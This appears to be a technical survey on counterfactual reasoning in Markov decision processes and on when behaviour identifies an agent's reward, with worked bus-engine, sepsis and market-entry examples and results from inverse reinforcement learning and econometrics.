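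They examined one of these patients more closely. All five counterfactual trajectories ended with the patient going home, but the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The MDP left out glucose, and glucose problems were fairly rare, so stopping treatment once the other three vital signs were normal seemed to be a reliable way to get a patient discharged. A doctor with the patient's chart could have spotted the mistake. The counterfactual trajectories were wrong, but they were still useful because they pointed to specific cases that somebody could check.

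### The counterfactual MDP

An analyst can combine the answers for a whole episode into a counterfactual MDP. It has the same states, actions and rewards as the original and starts in the episode's first state, but has a separate set of transition probabilities for each time step. To calculate them, the analyst uses the recorded transition at each step to update the probability distribution of the noise, then works out where every other state and action would have led, and with what probability. Repeating the recorded actions reproduces the recorded states exactly.

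Solving the Bellman equation in this MDP gives the best policy in hindsight. Suppose one engine replacement in ten leaves a worn engine in the bus, and this happened in March. In the counterfactual MDP, replacing the engine in March is certain to fail. Keeping the worn engine and earning 2 would therefore have been better, although replacement was the better choice at the time.

*Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* describes a 2021 method by Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues that uses counterfactual MDPs to explain how an outcome could have been better. The method finds the best policy that changes at most a given number of the recorded actions. Like most work in this area, it relies on the Gumbel-max model, so the recommended changes might differ under another structural causal model.

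### Bounds over every compatible model

Instead of choosing one SCM, we can find the lowest and highest answers that any compatible SCM can give. In the most general SCM, each value of the transition noise is a table listing the next state for every state and action. The bus has two states and two actions, so there are 2⁴ = 16 tables. A grid with 16 squares and four possible moves has 16⁶⁴, or about 10⁷⁷. An SCM gives each table a probability, so searching directly over all these probabilities quickly becomes impossible as the number of tables grows.

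Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that simple formulas can replace the search. Let p be the ordinary probability of the observed transition and q that of the transition in question. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability lies between

max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p) and min(1, q / p)

For the durable engine, p is 0.5 and q is 0.1, so the range is 0 to 0.2. But for states 2, 3 and 4 in Oberst and Sontag's example, the formulas allow any value from 0 to 1.

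To narrow such ranges, Lally and colleagues assume stability and a condition they call counterfactual monotonicity. Under this condition, observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual case, and not observing a possible outcome cannot make it more likely. In the four-state example, these assumptions limit the probability of state 2 to between 0.5 and 1, and that of state 4 to between 0 and 0.5. Analysts cannot test these assumptions with data either, but those who doubt them can drop them and use wider bounds.

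The Gumbel-max model can violate counterfactual monotonicity. In an example from Lally and colleagues, an agent could have moved to state 0, 1 or 2 and moved to state 1. If it had started elsewhere, it would have had a 0.6 chance of reaching state 2 and a 0.4 chance of reaching state 0. The Gumbel-max model raises the chance of state 2 to 0.65, even though the agent could have reached state 2 in the observed move and did not. Under the two assumptions, the chance is exactly 0.6.

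Lally and colleagues use the bounds to find policies that do as well as possible under the least favourable SCM. They compared these with Gumbel-max policies over 100 recorded paths in each environment. The table shows the average reward under the least favourable SCM:

| Environment | Robust policy | Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fairly predictable | 346 | 304 |
| Grid, very unpredictable | −81 | −230 |
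| Sepsis | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen lake | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | −99 | −221 |

The robust policies were bound to do better in this comparison, because the algorithm maximises this worst case. The informative result is the size of the loss an analyst risks by relying on Gumbel-max, which was large for sepsis. Results were more mixed when averaged over randomly chosen SCMs. For a sepsis path that ended badly, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average than the robust one, although neither reliably improved on what had happened.

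The average width of the bounds ranged from 0.08 in the predictable grid to 0.55 in the unpredictable one. Without the two assumptions, the widths were only slightly larger, at 0.10 and 0.65. Computing the bounds was 4 to 251 times faster than sampling from the Gumbel-max model.

### When the transition probabilities are estimates

Computing these bounds requires knowing the transition probabilities exactly. In a later paper, Lally and colleagues extended the bounds to probabilities estimated from recorded paths. The analyst computes a confidence interval for each transition probability, then finds the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities over every MDP within those intervals and every compatible SCM. If the intervals contain the true MDP with 90 per cent confidence, the bounds contain the true counterfactual MDP with at least that confidence.

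In a test on the predictable grid, a policy had a true expected reward of 333. These are the average bounds on its counterfactual reward over 100 recorded paths:

| Data used to estimate the MDP | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated paths | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 simulated paths | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 simulated paths | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

More data narrow the bounds towards the range from 249 to 387, but no further. The remaining uncertainty is about which SCM is right, and more records of the same kind can't reduce it.

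Lally and colleagues also look for the smallest number of recorded actions that would have had to change to guarantee a given expected reward. In one grid episode, an agent walked into a fire. Changing one action would have kept it out of the fire on most counterfactual paths, but it would never have reached the goal. Changing two would have got it to the goal on over 60 per cent of counterfactual paths. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated the number of changes needed, so an analyst who relied on it might blame a failure on one decision when fixing that decision would not have been enough.

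### Models that leave some randomness unexplained

The assumption of separate slips has a counterpart for transitions. *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) allows an equation to have several possible results for the same inputs. In an MDP, this means that if the counterfactual path has the same state and action as the recorded episode at a given step, it also has the same result at that step. Otherwise, the ordinary transition probabilities apply.

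The methods can now be compared on the four-state example, in which the agent actually reached state 2:

| Model of the transition noise | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Intervals in the order 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gumbel-max | 0 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Any compatible SCM | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
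| SCMs with stability and monotonicity | 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Nondeterministic model | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The nondeterministic model gives state 3 a probability of 0.25, which counterfactual stability forbids. This probability is reasonable if each action is like a separate lottery, because the result of one lottery gives no information about the result of another. Stability is therefore a substantive assumption about how the noise works. Beckers later proved that the nondeterministic model gives the same answers to questions of this kind as the SCM in which results for different inputs are independent. Its answers therefore lie within the bounds over all compatible SCMs.

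This model requires data on every real cause of an outcome, which medical records rarely include. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Lally, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) allows for one hidden factor that stays the same throughout an episode, and treats the remaining randomness as irreducible.

A hidden factor makes earlier events informative about later ones. Suppose half the buses run on hilly routes, where a good engine wears out with probability 0.8 each month, and half on flat routes, where the probability is 0.2. The records do not include the route. One bus wore out a good engine in January, and the manager kept the worn engine in February and March. If the manager had replaced it in February, what is the probability that the new engine would have worn out in March? Without a hidden factor, the answer would be 0.5. But the wear in January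 raises the probability of a hilly route from 0.5 to 0.8, so the answer is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Because the hidden factor is unobserved, the analyst has to assume a limit on its strength. Lally and colleagues use a parameter Δ, the most by which the factor can multiply or divide the odds of any transition. When Δ is 1 there is no hidden factor, and the bus routes correspond to a Δ of 4. To choose a value, they leave out each recorded variable in turn, measure how much this changes the odds, and assume that the hidden factor is no stronger than the strongest recorded variable. They then look for the policy with the best worst-case result.

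Lally and colleagues tested this on the sepsis simulator with diabetes hidden and rewards from −10 for death to 10 for discharge, using ten recorded trajectories each from diabetic and non-diabetic patients. For diabetic patients, the method predicted a worst-case improvement of 3.4 over the recorded treatment, and the actual improvement was 7.4. For non-diabetic patients, it predicted a worst-case loss of 0.5, but the actual result was a gain of 5.0. The predictions were therefore cautious, as intended. The improvements varied between patients by about as much as their average or more, so the sample is too small to show how large the benefit usually is. When the method ignored diabetes, its predictions were too optimistic, especially for diabetic patients.

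### When the observed path stops mattering

As a counterfactual path moves away from the recorded one, the record often becomes less informative about it. In the bus example, the recorded engine was already worn in March and was certain to stay worn, so the record contains no information about March's noise. Unless a hidden factor such as the route is involved, every SCM gives the ordinary probability of 0.5 for a new engine.

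*Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* shows that, more generally, the Gumbel-max model's counterfactual probabilities equal its ordinary ones when no next state is reachable both from the recorded state and action and from the counterfactual state and action. The model has a separate Gumbel draw for each next state, and the record gives no information about the draws for states that the recorded action could not have reached. From that point on, the counterfactual prediction is the same as the forecast for any other episode in that state.

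This loss of influence comes partly from choosing Gumbel-max. Suppose the recorded transition and the counterfactual one each had an ordinary probability of 0.5 and led to different sets of states. Gumbel-max gives the counterfactual transition a probability of 0.5, but other SCMs with the same transition probabilities can give it any value from 0 to 1, and in some of them the record completely determines the counterfactual outcome.

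To keep counterfactuals relevant to the recorded case, the paper restricts them to paths that can return, within k steps, to a state where the record still matters. This can rule out the best alternatives. In one grid, an agent fell into a dangerous square at its third step. No value of k up to 6 allowed an improvement, but with k = 7 the agent could reach the goal.

In an epidemic model with nine susceptible people and one infected person, the recorded policy was to do nothing. Without the restriction, the best answer was to vaccinate the infected person immediately, which ended the epidemic. That is good advice for any outbreak that starts this way, but it doesn't use any information specific to the recorded outbreak.

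The sepsis results were similar. For a patient who had neither died nor gone home by the end of the record, the best policy stayed close to the recorded path, and k = 3 was enough to find it. For a patient who died, improving the outcome usually required changing the first few treatments, which took the path far from the recorded one. Counterfactuals may therefore be least specific to the individual when the outcome was worst.

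### Effects that run through other agents

When several agents act in turn, changing one action also changes what the others do later. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* shows how to separate the effect through those later actions from the direct effect on the environment. In its main example, an AI assistant recommends treatments for a sepsis patient and a clinician can override them. At step 10 of one episode, the clinician accepted a recommendation of mechanical ventilation, and the treatment eventually failed. If the clinician had instead given drugs to raise the patient's blood pressure, the treatment would have had an estimated 0.82 chance of success.

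To measure how much of this effect comes from later decisions, the analyst keeps the original treatment at step 10 but has the clinician and the AI take the later actions they would have taken after the override. The chance of success is then 0.374. Adding the override's own effect on the patient raises it to 0.82. The agents' later actions therefore account for about 46 per cent of the total effect, and the environment, through the patient's state, accounts for the remaining 0.446, or 54 per cent.

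If we measure the environment's part by changing the treatment and holding all later actions fixed, the two parts don't always add up to the total effect, because a treatment may help only if later decisions are suited to it.

Dividing the agents' part of the effect between the clinician and the AI raises the same problem. In 600 failed treatments, the researchers found 8,728 single changes with an effect of at least 0.8. When they measured the clinician's and the AI's contributions separately, the sum differed from the joint effect by up to 95 per cent. They instead use the Shapley value, which averages what each agent adds over every order in which the agents could begin to respond. In the main example, it gives the AI the larger share.

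The researchers suggest using the split to assign blame. A clinician who should have foreseen the effect on the patient, but could not have known how the AI would respond, would bear 73.5 per cent of the blame in this case.

These percentages depend on noise monotonicity, the assumption that each variable's values can be ordered so that a higher noise value never produces a lower-ranked result. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) proves that this assumption is enough to identify counterfactual effects of this kind, and that an SCM satisfying it can represent any multi-agent MDP. But the analyst has to choose the ordering. Both interval models in the four-state example satisfy noise monotonicity, under different orderings, and they give opposite answers. A court that used such percentages would need a reason to prefer one ordering.

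### Does the agent respond to the change?

In most of these methods, the agent doesn't make a new plan. Oberst and Sontag ask what would have happened under a replacement policy that they supply. Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, do the same with a formal language for questions such as whether a robot would have stayed safe if its policy had been switched five steps earlier. Lally and colleagues compute the best actions for a given reward function, and these may differ from the actions the recorded agent would have taken.

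The multi-agent methods let agents respond, but only through their old policies. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023), for example, uses Gumbel-max equations for actions as well as states. An agent that receives different information may act differently, but its policy stays the same. These methods therefore suit post-policy interventions, to which the agent cannot adapt its policy.

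For an agent that would have known about the change, an observer can combine these methods with re-planning:

1. Infer the objective from the agent's behaviour, and update the choice noise and transition noise on the episode in question.
2. Change the relevant part of the model.
3. Re-plan with the inferred objective and the ordinary transition probabilities.
4. Run the episode again with the new policy and the updated noise.

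Step 3 should not use the counterfactual MDP, because it contains information about the noise that the agent did not have. An agent that planned with it would know in advance that a particular engine replacement was going to fail.

Suppose the company charges a permanent fee of 4 for each replacement, every replacement works, and the manager keeps a worn engine in March. If the company had announced in March that it was abolishing the fee, how likely is it that the bus would have had a good engine in April? At β = 1, the manager keeps a worn engine with probability 0.66 with the fee and 0.12 without it. If the observer redraws the choice noise, the probability of a good engine is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. If the noise consists of Gumbel shocks and the observer keeps the same shocks when removing the fee, any shocks that lead the manager to keep the engine without the fee would also lead the manager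 to keep it with the fee. The probability is then 1 − 0.12 / 0.66 = 0.82.

An observer who held both the old policy and the noise fixed would have given a probability of 0, because the engine was worn in March with or without the fee and the old policy does not depend on the announcement.

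## Which predictions hold when several objectives fit the same behaviour?

Many reward functions can produce the same policy, so even unlimited records of an agent's choices cannot fully determine its objective. Some interventions have the same predicted effect under all of these reward functions. For others, the predictions differ, and more records of the same kind would not show which is correct. Suppose first that the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the amount of choice noise, and that the agent's beliefs are correct.

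### Moving reward between time steps

Take any reward function and give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Potential shaping changes the reward as follows:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The reward now has Φ(s) subtracted in each state where the agent acts, and the discounted expected potential of the next state added. The next step subtracts that potential again, so on average the changes cancel along the whole path except for the first subtraction, which is the same whichever action the agent takes. Shaping therefore lowers every action value in a state by Φ(s). A Boltzmann policy depends only on the differences between action values, so it stays the same. Soft action values shift in the same way. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 as a way to speed up learning without changing what a program learns to do.

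Suppose a good engine has a potential of 8 and a worn one has a potential of 0. Shaping turns the bus manager's original reward, which comes from running engines, into one that comes partly from repairing them:

| State | Action | Running reward | Repair reward | Action value (running) | Action value (repair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Keep | 10 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Good | Replace | 0 | −4 | 8 | 0 |
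| Worn | Keep | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Worn | Replace | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

With the running reward, the manager replaces a worn engine to have a good one next month. With the repair reward, good and worn engines are both worth 8, and the manager replaces a worn engine because the replacement itself earns more than keeping it. In both cases, replacing a worn engine is worth 2 more than keeping it, and keeping a good engine is worth 8 more than replacing it, so nobody could tell from a maintenance log which reward is right.

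A Bayesian observer has the same difficulty. The two rewards give every possible record the same likelihood, so the odds between them stay at their prior value. In the blocked-route example, by contrast, trips from other starting points could have narrowed down the unknown reward h.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which changes to a reward function escape notice with each of several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited amount of it. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the state and action. This adds an ambiguity of its own, because an agent that cannot control which next state follows cares only about the average reward over the possible ones. The table gives their main results:

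| Data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| The action values themselves | How the reward for an action divides among next states |
| A noisy planner's policy in every state | The same, plus potential shaping |
| A noisy planner's recorded paths | The same, plus all rewards in places it cannot reach |
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The total reward of each complete episode | Shaping with zero potential in the starting states, and rewards in places the agent cannot reach |
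| Noisy comparisons of complete episodes | The same, except that the starting states may share any potential |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of episodes | Only the rewards for impossible transitions |

The results for policies assume that the observer knows the inverse temperature β. If a noisy planner's reward depends only on the state and action, its policy determines that reward up to potential shaping.

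Noise makes the data more informative here, provided it has the assumed form. An exactly optimal manager's choices show only which action is better, while a noisy manager's mistakes also show how much better it is. The same holds when someone judges which of two pieces of behaviour is preferable. Error-free judgements give only a ranking, but if the judge errs more often when the two are close, the error rate reveals the size of the difference.

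Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out objectives that the other allows. Within a single environment, however, most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities. They suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

### Interventions with one predicted effect

Suppose an intervention adds a known amount to some payoffs and leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. The observer adds the same amount to every reward function that fits the behaviour. Any two of these functions still differ only by potential shaping, so they imply the same policy, and the observer can predict it without identifying the reward function.

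A change in the transition probabilities breaks this argument, because the shaping term contains the old ones. If p changes to q, two rewards that used to differ only by shaping now also differ by

γ Σ (p(s′ | s, a) − q(s′ | s, a)) Φ(s′)

This remainder acts like an unknown bonus or fine, and it usually differs between actions. The two rewards for the bus manager give these probabilities of replacing a worn engine at β = 1:

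| Intervention | Running reward | Repair reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| A fee of 4 for each replacement | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Good engines wear out one month in ten | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| The payoff for replacing doubles | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The earlier prediction of 0.94 for the more durable engine therefore depended on the running reward. A manager with the repair reward would not respond to the added durability, because good and worn engines are worth the same to that manager. Doubling the payoff for replacing also leads to different predictions under the two rewards, even though it leaves the transitions unchanged. It adds nothing to a payoff of 0 but adds 4 to a payoff of 4, so the size of the change depends on the original payoff, which the observer cannot determine.

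### Paid for choosing or paid on arrival

In a smaller example, an agent can choose action a, which leads to a state x, or action b, which leads elsewhere and earns nothing. Under the choosing reward, the agent earns 1 for choosing a. Under the arrival reward, it earns nothing for choosing a but earns 1/γ one step later in x, which is worth 1 after discounting. With β = 2, an agent with either reward chooses a with probability e² / (e² + 1) = 0.881, so an observer can't tell from these choices which reward the agent has.

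| Situation | Choosing reward | Arrival reward |
|---|---|---|
| As observed | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Action b earns a bonus of 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Action a reaches x only 20 per cent of the time | 0.881 | 0.599 |

The bonus narrows the gap between the two actions from 1 to 0.5 under either reward. When action a usually fails to reach x, the gap stays at 1 under the choosing reward but falls to 0.2 under the arrival reward, so the agent chooses a with probability 0.881 or 0.599, respectively. An observer who considers the two rewards equally likely predicts the average, 0.74, and watching the agent longer in the original environment doesn't change that prediction.

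The prediction for the bonus requires a fixed noise scale. An agent with β = 1 and rewards twice as large would also choose a with probability 0.881 without the bonus. With a bonus of 0.5 for b, it would choose a with probability 0.818.

Potential shaping converts the choosing reward into the arrival reward if x has a potential of −1/γ and all other states have a potential of 0. But shaping preserves the preferred behaviour in every environment if it can depend on the state the agent actually reaches, rather than on an average over the old transition probabilities. This form of shaping turns the choosing reward into one that pays 1/γ in x and 1 whenever the agent chooses a but ends up somewhere else. The arrival reward pays nothing for such a failure. The observer has never seen the agent choose a and miss x, so the record provides no evidence about the reward for a failure.

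Skalse and colleagues prove that, if rewards can depend on the next state, the old behaviour places no limit on the average payoff of a state and action whose transition probabilities change. For any payoff we choose, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives that state and action that average payoff in the new environment. To predict anything about new transitions, an observer has to restrict the reward function in advance, for example by assuming that the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches.

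### The economists' classification

Economists found the same ambiguity by comparing the number of payoffs with the number of choice probabilities. A model with A actions and X states has A × X payoffs but only (A − 1) × X independent choice probabilities, which leaves X payoffs undetermined. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar published this result in 2002, following earlier work by Rust. The bus manager has four payoffs and two independent choice probabilities, and the two undetermined numbers correspond to the potentials of a good and a worn engine.

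For a decade, most researchers dealt with this by fixing enough payoffs to determine the rest. Victor Aguirregabiria showed in 2010 that, for choices between two actions over a limited time, the effect of adding a known amount to payoffs does not depend on which payoffs one fixes. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki extended this result to processes with no end in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (2013), as did Andriy Norets and Xun Tang in 2014. Both pairs also showed that the effect of a change in transition probabilities is generally not identified. Norets and Tang added that predictions remain identified if an intervention multiplies every payoff by the same known factor.

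Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give a test that covers almost any change to a model of this kind. By "counterfactual" they mean a re-planned prediction, as economists usually do. Let r_a be the list of payoffs for action a in every state, F_a the table of transition probabilities under a, and J any action chosen as a reference. The payoffs that fit the data then satisfy

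r_a = M_a r_J + b_a, where M_a = (I − γF_a)(I − γF_J)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, and the observer can calculate M_a and b_a from the data. The payoffs of the reference action are free, and they determine the others. Now suppose an intervention multiplies the payoffs of each action by a known matrix H_a, adds known amounts, and changes M_a to N_a by changing the transitions. The predicted behaviour is identified exactly when

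H_a M_a = N_a H_J for every action a

The known amounts do not appear in this condition, so they cannot make it fail. If nothing else changes, both sides equal M_a and the condition holds. If only the transitions change, the condition requires M_a to stay the same, which it rarely does. An observer can check the condition from the transition probabilities before estimating any payoffs.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues apply the test to the kinds of change that economists study most:

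| Change | Is the prediction identified? | A change of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a known amount to payoffs | Yes | A college tuition subsidy |
| Removing an action | Yes, if the states stay the same | Stopping patients from switching medicines |
| Adding an action | If its payoffs are a weighted average of existing ones | Offering farmers insurance |
| Changing payoffs by a percentage | Only in special cases | Paying a share of firms' entry costs |
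| Giving one group another group's payoffs | Only in special cases | Giving one generation of workers another's preferences |
| Changing transitions | Generally not | Making the demand for concrete more volatile |

Removing an action doesn't invalidate predictions, because shaping doesn't change the differences in value between the remaining actions. Predictions about swapping payoffs between two groups usually fail because the groups face different transitions. If the groups face the same transitions and the observer swaps all their payoffs, the prediction is only that one group will behave like the other.

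Whether the effect of a price change on Rust's demand curve for bus engines is identified depends on how the replacement cost changes. The effect of adding a known amount to the cost of every replacement is identified, but Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the effect of raising all replacement costs by a percentage is not, because these costs might vary with mileage in ways that cannot be inferred from Zurcher's decisions. Rust avoided the problem by assuming that a replacement costs the same at any mileage and that a new engine costs nothing to operate. He used the replacement cost inferred under those assumptions to convert dollars to units of choice noise, so the predicted effect of a fee in dollars also depends on the assumptions.

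Assumptions about the form of the payoffs can identify more predictions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that most published predictions about market volatility are identified once one accepts the payoff functions the researchers assumed. If those functions are wrong, the predictions may be wrong too, and the error may not be detectable from the original behaviour.

Welfare is harder to predict than behaviour. Under the running reward, a good engine is worth 8 more to the manager than a worn one, but under the repair reward the difference is zero, so a company could not learn from the maintenance log what the manager would give up for a better engine. It could still learn how much a permanent fee of 4 would hurt the manager, because both rewards give a loss of 4 with a worn engine and 1.33 with a good one.

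### Why setting a payoff to zero is not harmless

Researchers often set one payoff to zero and call this a normalisation, as if the choice could not affect their conclusions. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki examine models of firms that enter and leave a market. Researchers can estimate a firm's revenue and variable costs from sales data, but they must infer three other quantities from its decisions to enter and leave: the fixed cost of operating, the cost of entry, and the scrap value that the firm recovers when it leaves. These decisions determine only two combinations of the three, so researchers usually set the scrap value, or sometimes the fixed cost, to zero.

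Suppose a firm earns 3 a year before fixed costs and has a discount factor of 0.9. Its true fixed cost is 1, its entry cost is 8 and its scrap value is 7. At β = 1, the firm enters with probability 0.77 in any year it is outside the market, and leaves with probability 0.10 in any year it is inside. Two other sets of costs and scrap values fit these probabilities exactly. A researcher who sets the scrap value to zero infers a fixed cost of 1.7 and an entry cost of 1, while one who sets the fixed cost to zero infers an entry cost of 18 and a scrap value of 17.

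Now the government offers to pay a quarter of all entry costs, permanently:

| | True values | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred entry cost | 8 | 1 | 18 |
| Size of the subsidy | 2 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| Chance of entering | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Chance of leaving | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.73 |

The researcher who set the scrap value to zero expects almost no effect. The one who set the fixed cost to zero expects firms to enter and leave repeatedly to collect the subsidy. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. If the government had announced a subsidy of exactly 2, both researchers would have predicted the true probabilities, 0.80 and 0.40.

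The researcher can even get the direction of the effect wrong. If the true scrap value were 8.5 and the researcher set it to zero, they would infer an entry cost of −0.5. A subsidy that pays a quarter of a negative cost would make entry less attractive, so the researcher would predict that the subsidy discourages firms from entering.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues found a reversal of this kind with real data. Paul Scott had modelled how US landowners choose between growing crops and other uses, and had set some of the costs of switching to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added farmland sale prices, which indicate how much each state of the land is worth to its owner, and rejected the assumption that those costs were zero. The long-run response to higher crop returns is identified, so both versions of the model predict the same response. But they predict changes in opposite directions if the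 cost of replanting rises, as it might under a fertiliser tax.

Without such price data, a researcher can report a range of predictions. In the firm example, suppose the researcher knows only that the fixed cost and the scrap value are not negative. The two normalisations are then the extreme cases, and the firm's chance of leaving under the subsidy lies between 0.12 and 0.73. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, provide a general method for calculating such ranges and a way to allow for sampling error.

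### The discount factor

So far the observer has known how heavily the agent discounts the future. Choices alone do not reveal this either. Keep the payoff for replacing an engine at zero. The bus manager's behaviour then fits any discount factor γ, provided that keeping a good engine earns 8 + 4γ and keeping a worn one earns 8γ − 2. The candidates give very different predictions for a permanent fee of 4:

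| Discount factor | Payoff for keeping a good engine | Payoff for keeping a worn engine | Chance of replacing a worn engine after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 11.6 | 5.2 | 0.62 |

The observer must therefore also know the discount factor to predict a single effect of a known additive change. The same problem appeared in Rust's demand curves, where the curve for forward-looking managers crossed the curve for myopic ones.

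Most studies assume a discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99, according to Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*. Studies that estimate it often find lower values. Their paper shows how to estimate it from weak assumptions about the shape of the payoffs, such as that profits rise with prices or that each extra unit adds less than the one before. For instance, if an observer knows that keeping a worn engine never earns less in the current month than replacing it, then 8γ − 2 cannot be negative, so the discount factor γ must be at least 0.25. The method does not require setting a payoff to zero.

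One study applied its method to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. One group of farmers planted corn after corn about 40 per cent of the time. If the only assumption about payoffs is that a crop's payoff rises with its market profitability, this group's discount factor lies between 0.681 and 0.848, entirely below the range that most studies assume. The estimate also depends on the rest of the model, including the distribution of the choice noise.

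### When other agents respond

Games add another ambiguity, because an agent's payoff can depend on what its rivals do at the same moment. Suppose a rival enters a market half the time. One firm earns 4 from entering if the rival stays out and −2 if the rival enters, so it expects 1 on average. Another firm earns 1 from entering whatever the rival does. At β = 1, both firms enter with probability 0.73. If a regulator bans the rival, the first firm will enter with probability 0.98, while the second will still enter with probability 0.73.

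Even predictions that are safe for a single agent may not hold when its rivals also respond to the intervention. A known subsidy for every firm changes how often the rivals enter, so the averages the observer inferred no longer apply. The results of Kalouptsidi and colleagues still cover one firm's best response if its rivals' behaviour stays the same, but an industry-wide policy usually changes that behaviour.

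Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, calculate how much variation an observer needs to determine one player's payoffs up to a constant. If the payoffs can take any form, the observer needs data from at least two sets of transition probabilities. The observer also needs to see the rivals follow at least (MB − 1) / (M − 1) different policies, rounded up, where M is the number of states and B is the number of combinations of rival actions. With two states and one rival that can enter or stay out, the observer needs at least two sets of transition probabilities and three rival policies. More sets of transition probabilities cannot make up for too few rival policies. Assumptions about how payoffs depend on rivals, such as that only their number matters, reduce the variation needed.

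An observer may meet the requirement and still learn very little. Rival policies with entry probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 count as three different policies, but the observer would need an enormous sample to learn anything from such small differences. Liu and Lin studied American Airlines and Southwest on 241 US routes. Southwest was active in 95.4 per cent of the records, so there was little variation to learn from. Even for the best-measured effect of a rival on payoffs, the uncertainty was about six times as wide as the range of observed behaviour. Narrowing it to that range would take roughly 35 times as much information.

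Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, account for both ambiguity about payoffs and the possibility that a game has several equilibria. For every set of payoffs that fits the data, they work out every equilibrium of the changed game and the outcomes it could produce, then report all the resulting predictions. They also allow players to randomise, because some games have no equilibrium otherwise. For example, if three firms are arranged in a circle and each wants to enter exactly when the next one stays out, no fixed set of entry decisions suits all three. Their method applies to single decisions as well as games, but their worked example is a one-off entry game, not a process that unfolds over time.

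### Watching the agent in a second environment

An observer can narrow down a single agent's reward by watching it under different transition probabilities. In the example with actions a and b, suppose the agent earns c for choosing a and a discounted d for arriving in x. Its original behaviour shows that c + d = 1. In a second environment, where a reaches x only 20 per cent of the time, the agent chooses a with probability 0.731. This corresponds to a gap of 0.5 between the actions, so c + 0.2d = 0.5. The two equations give c = 0.375 and d = 0.625. The observer can now predict the agent's behaviour at any other level of reliability. For example, if a reaches x 60 per cent of the time, the agent will choose a with probability 0.818.

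In general, a change to the reward is undetectable in both environments only if it is potential shaping in both. Adding the same constant to every reward always meets this condition. If no other change does, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant, which has no effect on behaviour in a process that never ends. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch analysed this in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). Villin and colleagues summarise their result and related work as showing that two environments can be enough if their transitions differ sufficiently and the observer knows the agent's exact policy in both. The result also assumes that the agent can still reach every state in the long run, so that every part of the reward is tested.

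Each of these conditions either holds or fails, but how much an observer learns can vary by degree. If a reached x 99 per cent of the time in the second environment, the predicted probability of choosing a would be 0.8808 under the choosing reward and 0.8787 under the arrival reward. An observer would need over 90,000 recorded choices for that difference to equal two standard errors. If a reached x only 20 per cent of the time, about 12 choices would be enough.

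Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour replaced the yes-or-no condition with a graded one in *Towards the transferability of rewards recovered via regularized inverse reinforcement learning* (2024). They treat the undetectable reward changes in each environment as a subspace, like a plane through the origin, and measure the principal angles between the subspaces. If the angles are small, almost the same reward changes are undetectable in both environments, so observing the agent in the second adds little information. Larger angles let the observer rule out more rewards. They also give conditions under which a reward inferred from a limited number of demonstrations transfers to a new environment. These conditions also require the agent to cover the states well.

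### Choosing which environments to observe

If an observer can rearrange the environment, as in a laboratory or a driving simulator, the choice of arrangement matters because demonstrations are hard to collect. Villin and colleagues propose a two-phase method. The observer first watches the agent at least once in each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. The observer then always picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. An environment is informative about part of the reward if a small change in that part would noticeably change the agent's behaviour there.

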